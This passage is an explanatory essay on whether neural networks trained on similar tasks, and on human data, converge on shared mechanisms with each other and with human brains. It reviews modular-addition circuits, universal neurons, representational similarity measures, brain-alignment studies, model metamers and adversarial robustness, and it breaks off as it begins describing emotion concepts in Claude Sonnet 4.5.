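A language model starts from random weights and inherits no parts from a brain. If copying an output leads to a shared mechanism mainly when the copier already has the same parts, the butterflies are a poor precedent for expecting models to share mechanisms with people. They may be a better precedent for two models with the same architecture.

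### Parrots and the parts of speech they copy

Parrots are among the best animal mimics of human speech, but they make its sounds with a different organ. The human voice comes from vocal cords in the larynx, while a bird's comes from the syrinx, near the base of the windpipe (*Realistic three-dimensional avian vocal tract model demonstrates how shape affects sound filtering*). Biologists generally think humans and parrots evolved vocal learning separately, since their close relatives lack it. *Core and Shell Song Systems Unique to the Parrot Brain* discusses the possibility that vocal learning in parrots and songbirds has a shared origin.

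At a coarser level, the mechanisms do match. *Beat-based dancing to music has evolutionary foundations in advanced vocal learning* notes that parrots, like people, control both the source of the sound and the shape of the vocal tract that filters it. This is partly because vowels differ mainly in which frequencies the vocal tract strengthens. An animal that copies vowels needs some way to vary those frequencies, though it doesn't need lips or a human larynx.

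A parrot that only has to sound right also doesn't need the thought that led a person to speak. The grey parrot Alex had a harder task. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* describes how Alex learned words partly by imitation and partly because people selectively rewarded the sounds they wanted. If rewards depend on choosing the right word for an object, the bird has to connect the sound to something in the world, though it could do so differently from a person.

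### When copying the output requires copying the process

Suppose a model has to reproduce people's answers to addition problems. With two numbers below 100 there are 10,000 possible problems, and a model could memorise them all. With two ten-digit numbers there are about 10²⁰, far more than any network could store, so the model has to calculate. But it could still do so in binary or by any other method that gives the right totals.

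More varied text rules out more of the methods a model could be using to predict it. If people also write down their working, the model has to produce the digits they carry. If they make mistakes, it has to predict those too. Someone who forgets to carry will write 47 + 38 = 75 instead of 85, and a model that predicts when this happens needs some information about the human procedure. Correct answers provide little evidence about which method someone used, because all correct methods produce the same answers, but different methods tend to produce different mistakes.

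Variety may also favour one common process over many separate tricks. Suppose a trick for each kind of output uses a units of a network's capacity, while a shared process uses c units once and b more for each kind. With K kinds of output, the shared process is cheaper when

K > c / (a − b)

For a = 10, b = 2 and c = 100, that means 13 kinds or more. Human text describes the same people and objects in many ways, so a model that keeps track of them can reuse the information almost everywhere. This argument assumes that training tends to find the solution that needs fewer resources, which is plausible when capacity is scarce but not guaranteed. The shared process that needs the fewest resources in a network may also differ from the one that needs the fewest in a brain.

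Even very rich output might not settle the matter, because a process can be predicted without being used. An experienced teacher can tell which pupils will forget to carry when adding, without making that mistake herself. A model could similarly represent human reasoning as a fact about the writer and reach its own answers another way. The model also has to work out who is writing. The persona selection model, a theory of how assistants acquire their character, depends on this ability.

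On this reasoning, a model should resemble people most closely in the steps that they often write down and that affect many kinds of text. Writers rarely record how quickly an idea came to them or what they noticed but left out, so training on their text puts much less pressure on a model to match them in those respects.

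## Whether networks trained on the same task learn the same mechanism

Before comparing a language model with a person, it helps to know how closely networks resemble each other. Network researchers can test this more thoroughly than biologists can. Lenski's laboratory could restart one population of bacteria from frozen samples, but they can retrain a small network from new random weights, or change only the data, the task or the architecture (the way the units connect). They can also record every weight and the activity of every unit. Two runs with the same architecture resemble parallel evolution, because they start from nearly the same state.

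Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures are quite different. They liken such results to convergent evolution. However, these matching outputs could still come from different steps inside the networks.

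The universality hypothesis goes back to a 2015 paper by Yixuan Li and colleagues and to 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues on image-recognition circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak universality, in which networks learn similar algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their representations also converge on a shared form. The survey finds support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models, and less support for the strong form.

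### Adding numbers on a circle

The most closely studied test case is modular addition, or addition that wraps around. On a 12-hour clock, for example, eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. The experiments below used n = 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs, and held out 10% of them for testing.

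Trained networks place the numbers on a circle. The number a gets the angle

θₐ = 360° × f × a / n

and the network stores its coordinates, cos θₐ and sin θₐ. The frequency f sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. A network usually has several circuits with different frequencies.

The "clock" method adds the two angles. With n = 12 and f = 1, the number 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their sum is 450°, which is the same as 90°, the position of 3. To do this with coordinates, a network has to multiply them:

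cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ × cos θ_b − sin θₐ × sin θ_b

The "pizza" method only adds the coordinates. The result is a point in the direction halfway between the two numbers, at a distance from the centre of

2 × cos((θₐ − θ_b) / 2)

For 7 and 8, the point is at 225° and is 1.93 from the centre. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, the point is at 45°, in the opposite direction. Doubling either angle gives 90°. The points for all pairs that add up to 3 therefore lie on one line through the centre, and later layers can read the answer from that line.

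The pizza method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle cancel out, so 0 and 6 on a 12-hour clock give a point at the centre, which lies on every line. Using several frequencies solves this. With n = 59 and f = 1, the numbers 0 and 29 are 177° apart and give a point only 0.05 from the centre. With f = 2, they are 6° apart and give a point 2.00 from the centre.

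### The dispute over clocks and pizzas

In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that networks trained on this one task used different methods. They compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture of language models. A transformer's attention component sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. Networks that could learn their attention settings appeared to use the clock method, and those with fixed, uniform attention the pizza method. This looked like a counterexample to universality. If tiny networks could learn unrelated circuits for one simple task, a large model might contain many.

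Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of network do the same thing. Their argument starts from an earlier finding that each neuron in the first layer after attention computes roughly

N(a, b) = cos(θₐ + φ₁) + cos(θ_b + φ₂)

before its nonlinear step, where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed angles that differ between neurons. If the two angles are equal, so that both are φ, this becomes

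N(a, b) = cos φ × (cos θₐ + cos θ_b) − sin φ × (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)

The two brackets are the coordinates of the pizza method. Neurons with the same frequency are then all mixtures of the same two numbers, and together they trace out a flat disc. If φ₁ and φ₂ are unrelated, the neurons carry four numbers (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b) and trace out a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case produces the clock. Adding the coordinates of a to those of b flattens the torus into the disc.

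Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then looked at trained networks, including one of the original "clock" networks. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group of that network's neurons, and the group formed the same disc as the neurons of a "pizza" network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, both kinds of transformer mostly had nearly equal angles. Both responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which is the weakness expected of the pizza method. A simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus.

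| Level of comparison | Do the networks match? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | Not necessarily, because many work equally well |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Yes for the two transformers (disc), no for the side-by-side network (torus) |
| Overall scheme | Yes: all place numbers on circles, combine them and end with something close to a circle of answers |

The first row allows a lot of variation. For n = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, so a network that uses five of them could have any of 118,755 sets. Two networks could therefore have no frequency in common and still add in the same way.

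This dispute is partly factual and partly about which differences count. For these architectures, there is now good evidence that the supposed clock networks don't compute the sum of the angles in the first layer, although it relies on an approximate description of the neurons. As for which differences count, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that networks may learn either one universal shape or a flattened version of it. By that standard, a disc and a torus would be the same kind of solution, even though only the torus has holes. The standard is adequate for judging whether two networks add numbers in broadly the same way, but not for copying a first-layer edit from one network to another, because the edit might rely on information that only the torus keeps.

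### Neurons that recur across training runs

Researchers compare language models by looking for matching parts, because nobody can write down a whole model's algorithm as an equation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, tiny by current standards. They recorded each neuron's activity on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for its best match in another copy.

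With thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate with any given one by chance. Nandan and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline, which they measured by randomly mixing together the neurons in the other copy's layer and finding the best match again. This mixing scrambles the individual neurons but keeps most of the layer's information. They called a neuron universal if its correlation with its best match in the unmixed layer exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

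| Required excess correlation | Universal neurons, late in training |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.4% |

These are averages over pairs of models, so the share of neurons that recur in all five copies cannot be higher. Over 80% of the universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training. Removing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the rest reportedly had little effect. The second result is surprising, because the rest make up about 94% of the neurons tested, and it needs replication.

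The copies may work the same way despite the low percentages, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and two networks can carry the same information in different combinations of neurons. Similarly, two animals could share a circuit even if their individual cells don't match one to one. To detect this kind of similarity, researchers have to compare patterns of activity across a whole layer.

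### How researchers score similarity

Most measures check whether items that are similar in one model's representations are also similar in the other's, without comparing individual neurons. Researchers give both models the same items, such as photographs, and record each model's representation of each item. If one model takes text and the other takes images, each item is an image with its caption.

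The simplest measure is mutual nearest-neighbour agreement. For each item, one finds the k most similar items in each model and calculates the share that appears on both lists. If k is 10 and the lists share three items, the score for that item is 0.3. The overall score is the average over all items. Two unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items.

Other measures take all the similarities into account. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, describe several, of which centred kernel alignment (CKA) is the most popular. Let Kᵢⱼ be the similarity between items i and j in the first model, and Lᵢⱼ their similarity in the second, after subtracting each model's average representation. Then

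CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs, including each item paired with itself. The score is 1 if the two tables of similarities are proportional. Another measure, Procrustes distance, rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over.

Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. If the combined network works well, the two original networks have compatible representations where they were joined.

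### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a strong form of universality, in which networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph of a red ball and the words "red ball" both come from the same thing in the world, so on this view a good enough model of either should end up representing that thing. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects.

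Part of the evidence came from earlier experiments in which researchers stitched together networks trained on images of objects and networks trained on images of places. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones. Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other. They then compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its nearest neighbours agreed with those of the vision models, even though the language models had not been trained on images.

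The agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one such pair of models, with 1,024 items and k = 10, against about 0.01 expected by chance. The hypothesis was attractive because of the upward trend. Later work has tested whether the trend is real and what kind of similarity it reflects.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can score higher without being more alike. One is width, the number of values in a representation. In a very wide representation, each random item is similar mainly to itself. Two unrelated models of this kind both produce similarity tables with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so their CKA is high. This effect grows roughly in proportion to width divided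 by the number of items. Nearest-neighbour agreement doesn't have this problem, because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours (k) and the number of items (n).

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 comparisons, and the highest of 768 scores will be higher by chance than the highest of 100.

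Gröger and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the captions, so that each picture was paired with the wrong text, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took as a threshold the score that only 5% of the results exceeded, and rescaled the real score:

corrected score = (real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Scores below the threshold become 0. A real score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.17. They then calculated how strongly each measure still tracked the capability of the language model:

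| Measure | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour agreement | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry of their representations. This resembles the echolocation case, where a comparison with cows removed most of the apparent convergence but some hearing genes still stood out.

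*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour agreement is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure takes the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model and counts how many links two models share. The overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs of language and vision models, and it generally rose with model size.

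They then made both measures stricter by giving each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log(length in model 1 / length in model 2)| / τ)

With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to 0.39. The average corrected score for neighbours fell to 39% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01, and the score for links fell almost identically. Some decline is inevitable because the weights can only lower the score, but the upward trend with model size also flattened, which is more informative. As models grow, their representations become more alike in which items they group together, but much less so in how far apart those items are.

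The global measure partly reflects local structure, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the set. This may partly explain why the two measures were so closely correlated (0.97) across the 204 pairs. You et al. have shown that distances matter more than Gröger et al.'s conclusion suggests, but the evidence for agreement on a large scale is weaker.

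### What happens with more items

Both of these re-tests used the same 1,024 pictures and captions, which Koepke and colleagues argue is too few. In a small collection, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include most of the other vehicles, so any two models that recognise vehicles will have similar neighbours for it. In a collection of millions, there are enough cars that the nearest neighbours in a vision model may be cars photographed from the same angle, while those in a language model are captions about the same make.

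They kept the same 1,024 items as queries but looked for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million items, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that over 99% of the neighbours differed. Pairs of models that use the same kind of input scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure still worked at that scale. When k was set to 1% of the collection's size, agreement between text and images stayed stable as the collection grew. The similarity that Huh and colleagues found is therefore real but coarse, holding for broad neighbourhoods more than for the closest items.

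Agreement between vision and language models rose as captions became longer, but levelled off at between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that ranks all the similarities, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models.

The upward trend also weakened in newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and checked whether those that outperformed the 2024 study's best model continued that study's trend line. These models partly did on two of the older measures of language ability. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the new models' scores worse than guessing their average. However, the researchers kept the same vision models, and a better vision model might agree more closely with the new language models.

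### Robust models

A network can misclassify an image after changes so small that people can hardly see them. Developers can make a network more robust by including such altered images in its training. In 2022 Haydn Jones and colleagues proposed that the extra demand of robustness makes networks converge, so that we could learn about all robust models by studying one.

Klabunde and colleagues tested this with more datasets and four measures of similarity. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, more robust models had more similar representations on every measure. On a 100-category subset and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, only one measure, nearest-neighbour agreement, clearly rose with robustness. The models' predictions didn't converge on any dataset, and on ordinary images robust models agreed with each other less often than standard models did. Robust models also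 usually make more mistakes on ordinary images, which gives them more opportunities to disagree.

A further experiment tested whether the models rely on the same features. The researchers altered an image, such as one of a dog, until a model represented it almost as it represented a target image, such as one of a fish. They then showed the altered image to a second model, which would respond as it did to the fish only if it relied on the same features. Robust models passed this test more often than standard ones, though not always. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreements on ordinary images to the final layer, which turns a representation into a category, and retraining only that layer made the predictions more alike. Two models can therefore come to detect more similar features but still use them differently.

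### Whether harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Huh and colleagues explain convergence by what they call selective pressures. One of these draws on what Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins named the contravariance principle, that harder goals have fewer solutions. Huh and colleagues apply it to the number of tasks. Any representation that works for both recognising animals and judging distances also works for recognising animals, so adding a task can only reduce the options. They add that a larger network is more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one.

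The first step is sound, and the same reasoning explains why unrelated animals have the same few changes in their sodium channels. But we can't tell from it how many solutions each task removes, or whether the remaining ones are alike. The model circuits that reproduced the lobster's rhythm met 15 requirements and still differed in most of their synapses. A larger network can also represent more solutions, including more equally good ones, so increasing a network's size could counteract the effect of adding tasks.

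Among the 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more alike, which fits the argument. But the comparison did not correct for chance, and good models may also resemble each other because their developers use similar architectures and data. The robust models fit the argument only partly, because requiring robustness made representations more similar on the dataset with the most categories but not consistently on the others.

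Modular addition is evidence that a task's difficulty is not the only thing that determines whether networks learn the same mechanism. It is about as easy as a task can be, yet several architectures learned closely related solutions. A network could pass the training examples by memorising them, though it would then fail on new pairs. Something besides the task must have limited which solutions the networks learned, probably the way gradient descent works and the building blocks these architectures share. An easy task can therefore produce similar mechanisms if the learners are similar enough, much as related animals often reuse the same gene when other genes would work.

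The comparison of text and images also suggests that harder tasks make two networks more alike only where both need the same distinctions. Language models became much better at reasoning without becoming much more like vision models. Their tasks became harder, but not in ways that constrain a vision model. To predict the next word, a model needs to know that a car is a vehicle and often which make it is, but it seldom needs to know the angle from which someone photographed the car.

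## Whether models trained on human data resemble human brains

Researchers can't retrain a brain or record all of its neurons, so they compare networks with brains much more coarsely than they compare networks with each other. Most use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a huge number of neurons, so even a perfect match with a brain scan would provide little evidence about wiring.

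### Predicting a brain's responses

The usual method is to give a person and a network the same images and predict the person's responses from the network's. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second videos in a scanner. For each voxel, they fitted a weighted sum:

predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

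Here x₁ to xₙ are the values in one layer of the network. The researchers chose the weights w using 1,000 of the videos and scored the predictions on the other 102. A score of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than guessing the average response every time. Testing on separate videos is essential because each layer supplied 5,919 values. With more weights than videos, the sum could fit all 1,000 responses exactly and still be useless for predicting new ones.

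A high score shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can predict the voxel's response, but not that the network and the brain arrive at that information in the same way. The two codes for locating sounds illustrate the difference. In an idealised version of the barn owl's code, one neuron fires for each time difference, while in the mammalian code a hemisphere's activity rises and falls gradually. Weighting each owl neuron by the hemisphere's activity at that neuron's time difference predicts the hemisphere's activity perfectly, although the circuits differ. The reverse prediction fails because no weighted sum of the two hemispheres' broad curves produces a narrow peak. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) recommends predicting in both directions, with the kind of mapping that works between two animals, to test whether the model could pass for another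 animal.

The score also depends on how much freedom the mapping has. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used models to identify which of 515 images matched a person's brain activity. When the mapping could do little more than rotate a model's representations, the best model's first choice was right 29% of the time. Fitting the weights freely raised this to 51%. Matching one person's brain activity to another's gave 82%.

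### Shen and colleagues' 630 models

In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues present their results as evidence of convergent evolution. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with brain scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions that other people had written for the photographs. The researchers used centred kernel alignment (CKA), one of the measures for comparing two networks, rather than fitting weights. They calculated CKA for 180 regions of the cortex and averaged the nine highest scores.

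*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, reports that more capable models were more similar to the brain. The correlation was 0.89 for language models, ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, and 0.53 for vision models, ranked by accuracy on ImageNet. Part of this is due to size, since larger models tend to be more capable. Controlling for size reduced the correlations to 0.54 and 0.31. Capability then accounts for about 29% and 10% of the remaining variation in brain similarity, compared with 79% and 28% of all the variation before the adjustment.

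Shen and colleagues also tested copies of some models saved during training. In the language models, brain similarity began to rise after about 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when scores on two language tests were halfway to their maximum. In the vision models, similarity reached about 85% of its maximum after a fifth of training, while accuracy rose more gradually. Earlier similarity helped predict later performance in 9 of 10 statistical tests, and earlier performance helped predict later similarity in 3 of 10. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a step towards high performance.

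### From correlation to shared mechanism

There may be a simpler explanation for why similarity to the brain rises before performance. A network may learn broad distinctions early, such as the one between animals and vehicles, and these may be enough to raise its similarity score. Telling dog breeds apart takes longer. The same order would appear even if this later progress required nothing brain-like. In the middle layers of the language models, similarity declined somewhat after the first 10% of training, while performance was still improving. To find out whether brain-like representations are necessary, researchers would have to prevent a network from forming them and see whether it could still learn the task.

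The correlation is stronger for language models but harder to interpret. The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, so the study doesn't test whether language models process language as people do. The captions also put some human structure into the input, because they record what someone thought worth mentioning about a picture, and more capable models may simply extract more of that structure. And the 36 models, like closely related species, are not independent cases, because they come from a small number of families and some are modified versions of others.

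CKA tends to rise with a network's width, but this is probably not the main explanation here. The effect weakens with more images, and Shen and colleagues found similar rankings with nearest-neighbour measures.

The trend may even reverse among the best vision models. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) examined how well networks predict the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. On a public benchmark, predictions improved as models' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then got worse as accuracy rose further. They found a similar reversal when they tested hundreds of models on a second set of recordings. A 2023 model was more accurate than people at labelling photographs, but it predicted the neurons' responses no better than a 2019 model.

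Shen and colleagues took their vision models from the same public library and still found a positive correlation. Both results can be right, because a rise across hundreds of weaker models can outweigh a decline among the best. The studies also used different species and measures.

Linsley and colleagues think the best models have learned to use features that people don't. They asked people to mark the parts of each image that identify the object, and the most accurate models relied more on other things, such as the background. When they trained networks to rely on the marked parts, the networks also became better at predicting the monkey neurons. So the divergence isn't inevitable, but getting rid of it took additional pressure from human data.

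For language, some high scores reflect the lack of a proper chance baseline. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made moments apart look alike. Feghhi and Hadidi (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, found that when researchers randomly split recordings into training and test sets, a feature that captures only closeness in time predicts brain activity better than language models do. Untrained language models had also scored well, but they explained nothing beyond sentence length and position.

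*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied stricter tests to three collections of brain recordings. The controls included random features and the model's own features shifted in time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat the best control. The tests detected similarity between repeated recordings in one collection, which shows they can give a positive result. But they failed to detect similarity between different people's brains in another, so they could also miss a modest similarity between a model and a brain.

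### An older dispute about vision models

Höfling and colleagues cite *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers et al., 2022) for the objection that claims of brain-likeness usually rest on correlations, which researchers rarely test causally. In photographs, for example, an animal's shape and the texture of its coat nearly always go together, so a network that relied on texture and a brain that relied on shape could respond alike to almost every photograph. Researchers can tell them apart only with images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Most standard vision models rely more on texture than people do.

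One reply, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023), argues that a successful model must explain both observational data and the results of experiments designed to test hypotheses. Another, *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), argues that the remedy is better data and learning algorithms. The networks trained on people's markings are some evidence for the second reply. Neither reply treats a high prediction score as sufficient evidence of a shared mechanism.

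### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks and brains are similar because capable systems converge on one representation of reality. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue that representations instead depend on each system's constraints. The name refers to an animal's Umwelt, the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't. A network's constraints include its architecture, training data and objective. On this view, two systems should be similar where their constraints overlap, and their differences may be useful adaptations rather than errors.

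Very different models predict brain data about equally well, especially when the mapping from model to brain is flexible. In Höfling and colleagues' comparison, the best models included one trained on unlabelled video, one trained to match images with text, and one trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. With fitted weights, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did.

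Höfling and colleagues then added a test that separated these models. They measured how well each region of one person's brain matched every region of another's. Each region had a characteristic pattern of matches, which was very consistent between people. A model layer that matches an early visual area should show that area's pattern, including its weaker match with later areas. No model matched the brain patterns as closely as people's patterns matched each other, and the video models that led the ordinary ranking did badly for most regions.

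Bosch and colleagues attribute the remaining similarity to what the models have in common. People took the training photographs, mostly of human surroundings, and chose the categories. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained versions of one vision model from scratch on ordinary photographs, satellite images or biological images. The largest models trained on the most human-centred photographs were the most brain-like. Model size and the amount of training each had an independent effect, as the Platonic hypothesis would predict.

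Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, provide better evidence for a common core. They split networks' representations into dimensions and found that the ones shared by networks with different designs, tasks and data were also the most brain-like. Fewer than ten of these dimensions preserved most of a network's similarity to the brain. That counts against the idea that the similarity depends on details of a network's design, but a match on so few dimensions is very coarse.

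The strongest theoretical argument for convergence comes from Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*. They distinguish a weak match, in which a weighted-sum mapping converts one network's representations into the other's, from a strong match, in which individual units correspond. They prove that if two networks match weakly in two adjacent layers, then under certain conditions

share of units that match strongly in the earlier layer ≥ m / d

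where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the smallest number with which the layer could do the task. Harder tasks need more units, so m is larger. They also prove that if two sufficiently minimal networks match weakly in their final layer, they match in the earlier layers too.

If a task needs 90 of a layer's 100 units, at least 90% of them must match, but if it needs 90 of 10,000, the guarantee covers only 0.9%. Brains and large networks probably have many more units than they need, and real neurons don't follow the simple rules that the proofs assume. The theorems therefore show when a weak match would be good evidence of a strong one, but they don't show that current models meet those conditions.

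The Umwelt hypothesis also has a weakness, because almost any pattern of similarity could be attributed to overlapping constraints after the fact. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance which constraints matter. Bosch and colleagues suggest studying networks trained on very different data, such as smell or echolocation. If those networks resembled human brains as closely as current ones do, that would count against the hypothesis.

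### Images that are identical only to a network

Two crabs' circuits can behave alike until heat disturbs them, and ordinary photographs can likewise hide differences between a network and a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created images to expose these differences. They recorded a layer's activity f(x₀) in response to a photograph x₀. Then they started with random noise x and adjusted it step by step to reduce

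distance between f(x) and f(x₀)

This procedure applies gradient descent to the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The result is a "model metamer", an image that produces almost the same activity as the photograph in that layer and all later ones. The network therefore gives both images the same label.

If a network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people would recognise its metamers. Participants had to assign each image to one of 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, but with those from the last layers of ten standard networks, their accuracy was close to the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these images looked like noise. Metamers of speech networks were similarly hard to recognise. Neither training without labels nor training that made networks rely less on texture solved the problem.

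Three of these networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. Across a larger set of models, scores on the benchmark had no statistically significant relationship with how recognisable the metamers were. A network can therefore be among the best at predicting the brain's responses to photographs and still respond to noise as it would to a photograph of a dog.

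Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, and those they did recognise tended to be recognisable to people. Much of the mismatch with human perception therefore comes from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people can recognise some images made to match several networks at once. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that what networks share is more human-like than what is specific to each.

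People might have quirks of their own, but nobody can check, because making images that reveal them requires full access to a brain's activity. Feather and colleagues reply that some changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the models' quirks, so a system can recognise objects without them. That makes it plausible that people have fewer quirks than the models, but it isn't direct evidence.

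### Adversarial images and the multi-resolution classifier

Adversarial images show the opposite mismatch, because their tiny changes fool a network but not a person. Training networks on such images made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than natural images. But among these networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

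Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, suggest that the problem comes partly from how classifiers learn. A person's view of an object changes as their eyes move, whereas a classifier usually learns from still images with one label each. Their classifier receives several versions of an image at once, at different resolutions and with random noise and small shifts. It also combines the predictions of several layers so that no single layer determines the result.

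The classifier's errors became more human-like. When the researchers altered an image to make the classifier favour another category, the changes often looked like that category to people, whereas with an ordinary classifier they usually look like noise. The researchers proposed that a classifier with interpretable errors would also be robust, and reported high accuracy on adversarial images.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier with the published code and attacked it more thoroughly. The attacks could change each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories instead of 10.

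| Images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 89% | 64% |
| Altered by the original attack | 62% | 48% |
| Altered by the stronger attacks | 11% | 14% |

The original attack missed most of the harmful changes because it followed the gradient of the classifier's error, which the random noise and the method of combining guesses made unreliable. Zhang and colleagues averaged over many random versions of each image and designed their changes on a simpler classifier that took the mean of the layers' guesses. The same changes then fooled the full classifier. An early version of their report overstated the damage because a bug allowed changes that were too large, but the figures above are corrected.

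Some of the successful changes still looked meaningful to people, such as one that made the classifier label a cat as a dog, but others did not. A classifier's errors can therefore look human-like when its makers search for them, but someone who searches harder can find errors that look much less so.

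## Human-like concepts in language models and what they imply about motives

Researchers can compare patterns of activity in a language model, and they can also change a pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments help to separate three claims: that a model represents a human concept such as desperation, that the representation affects what the model does, and that it affects the model the way desperation affects a person. Evidence for one claim can leave the others open. A detective, for example, needs a detailed concept of greed but may not be greedy.

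### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their employer, Anthropic, developed. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "brooding" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, with instructions never to use the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers then ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion they calculated

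emotion pattern = average activity in its stories − average activity across all emotions

They also removed the main ways in which activity varied during emotionally neutral conversations.

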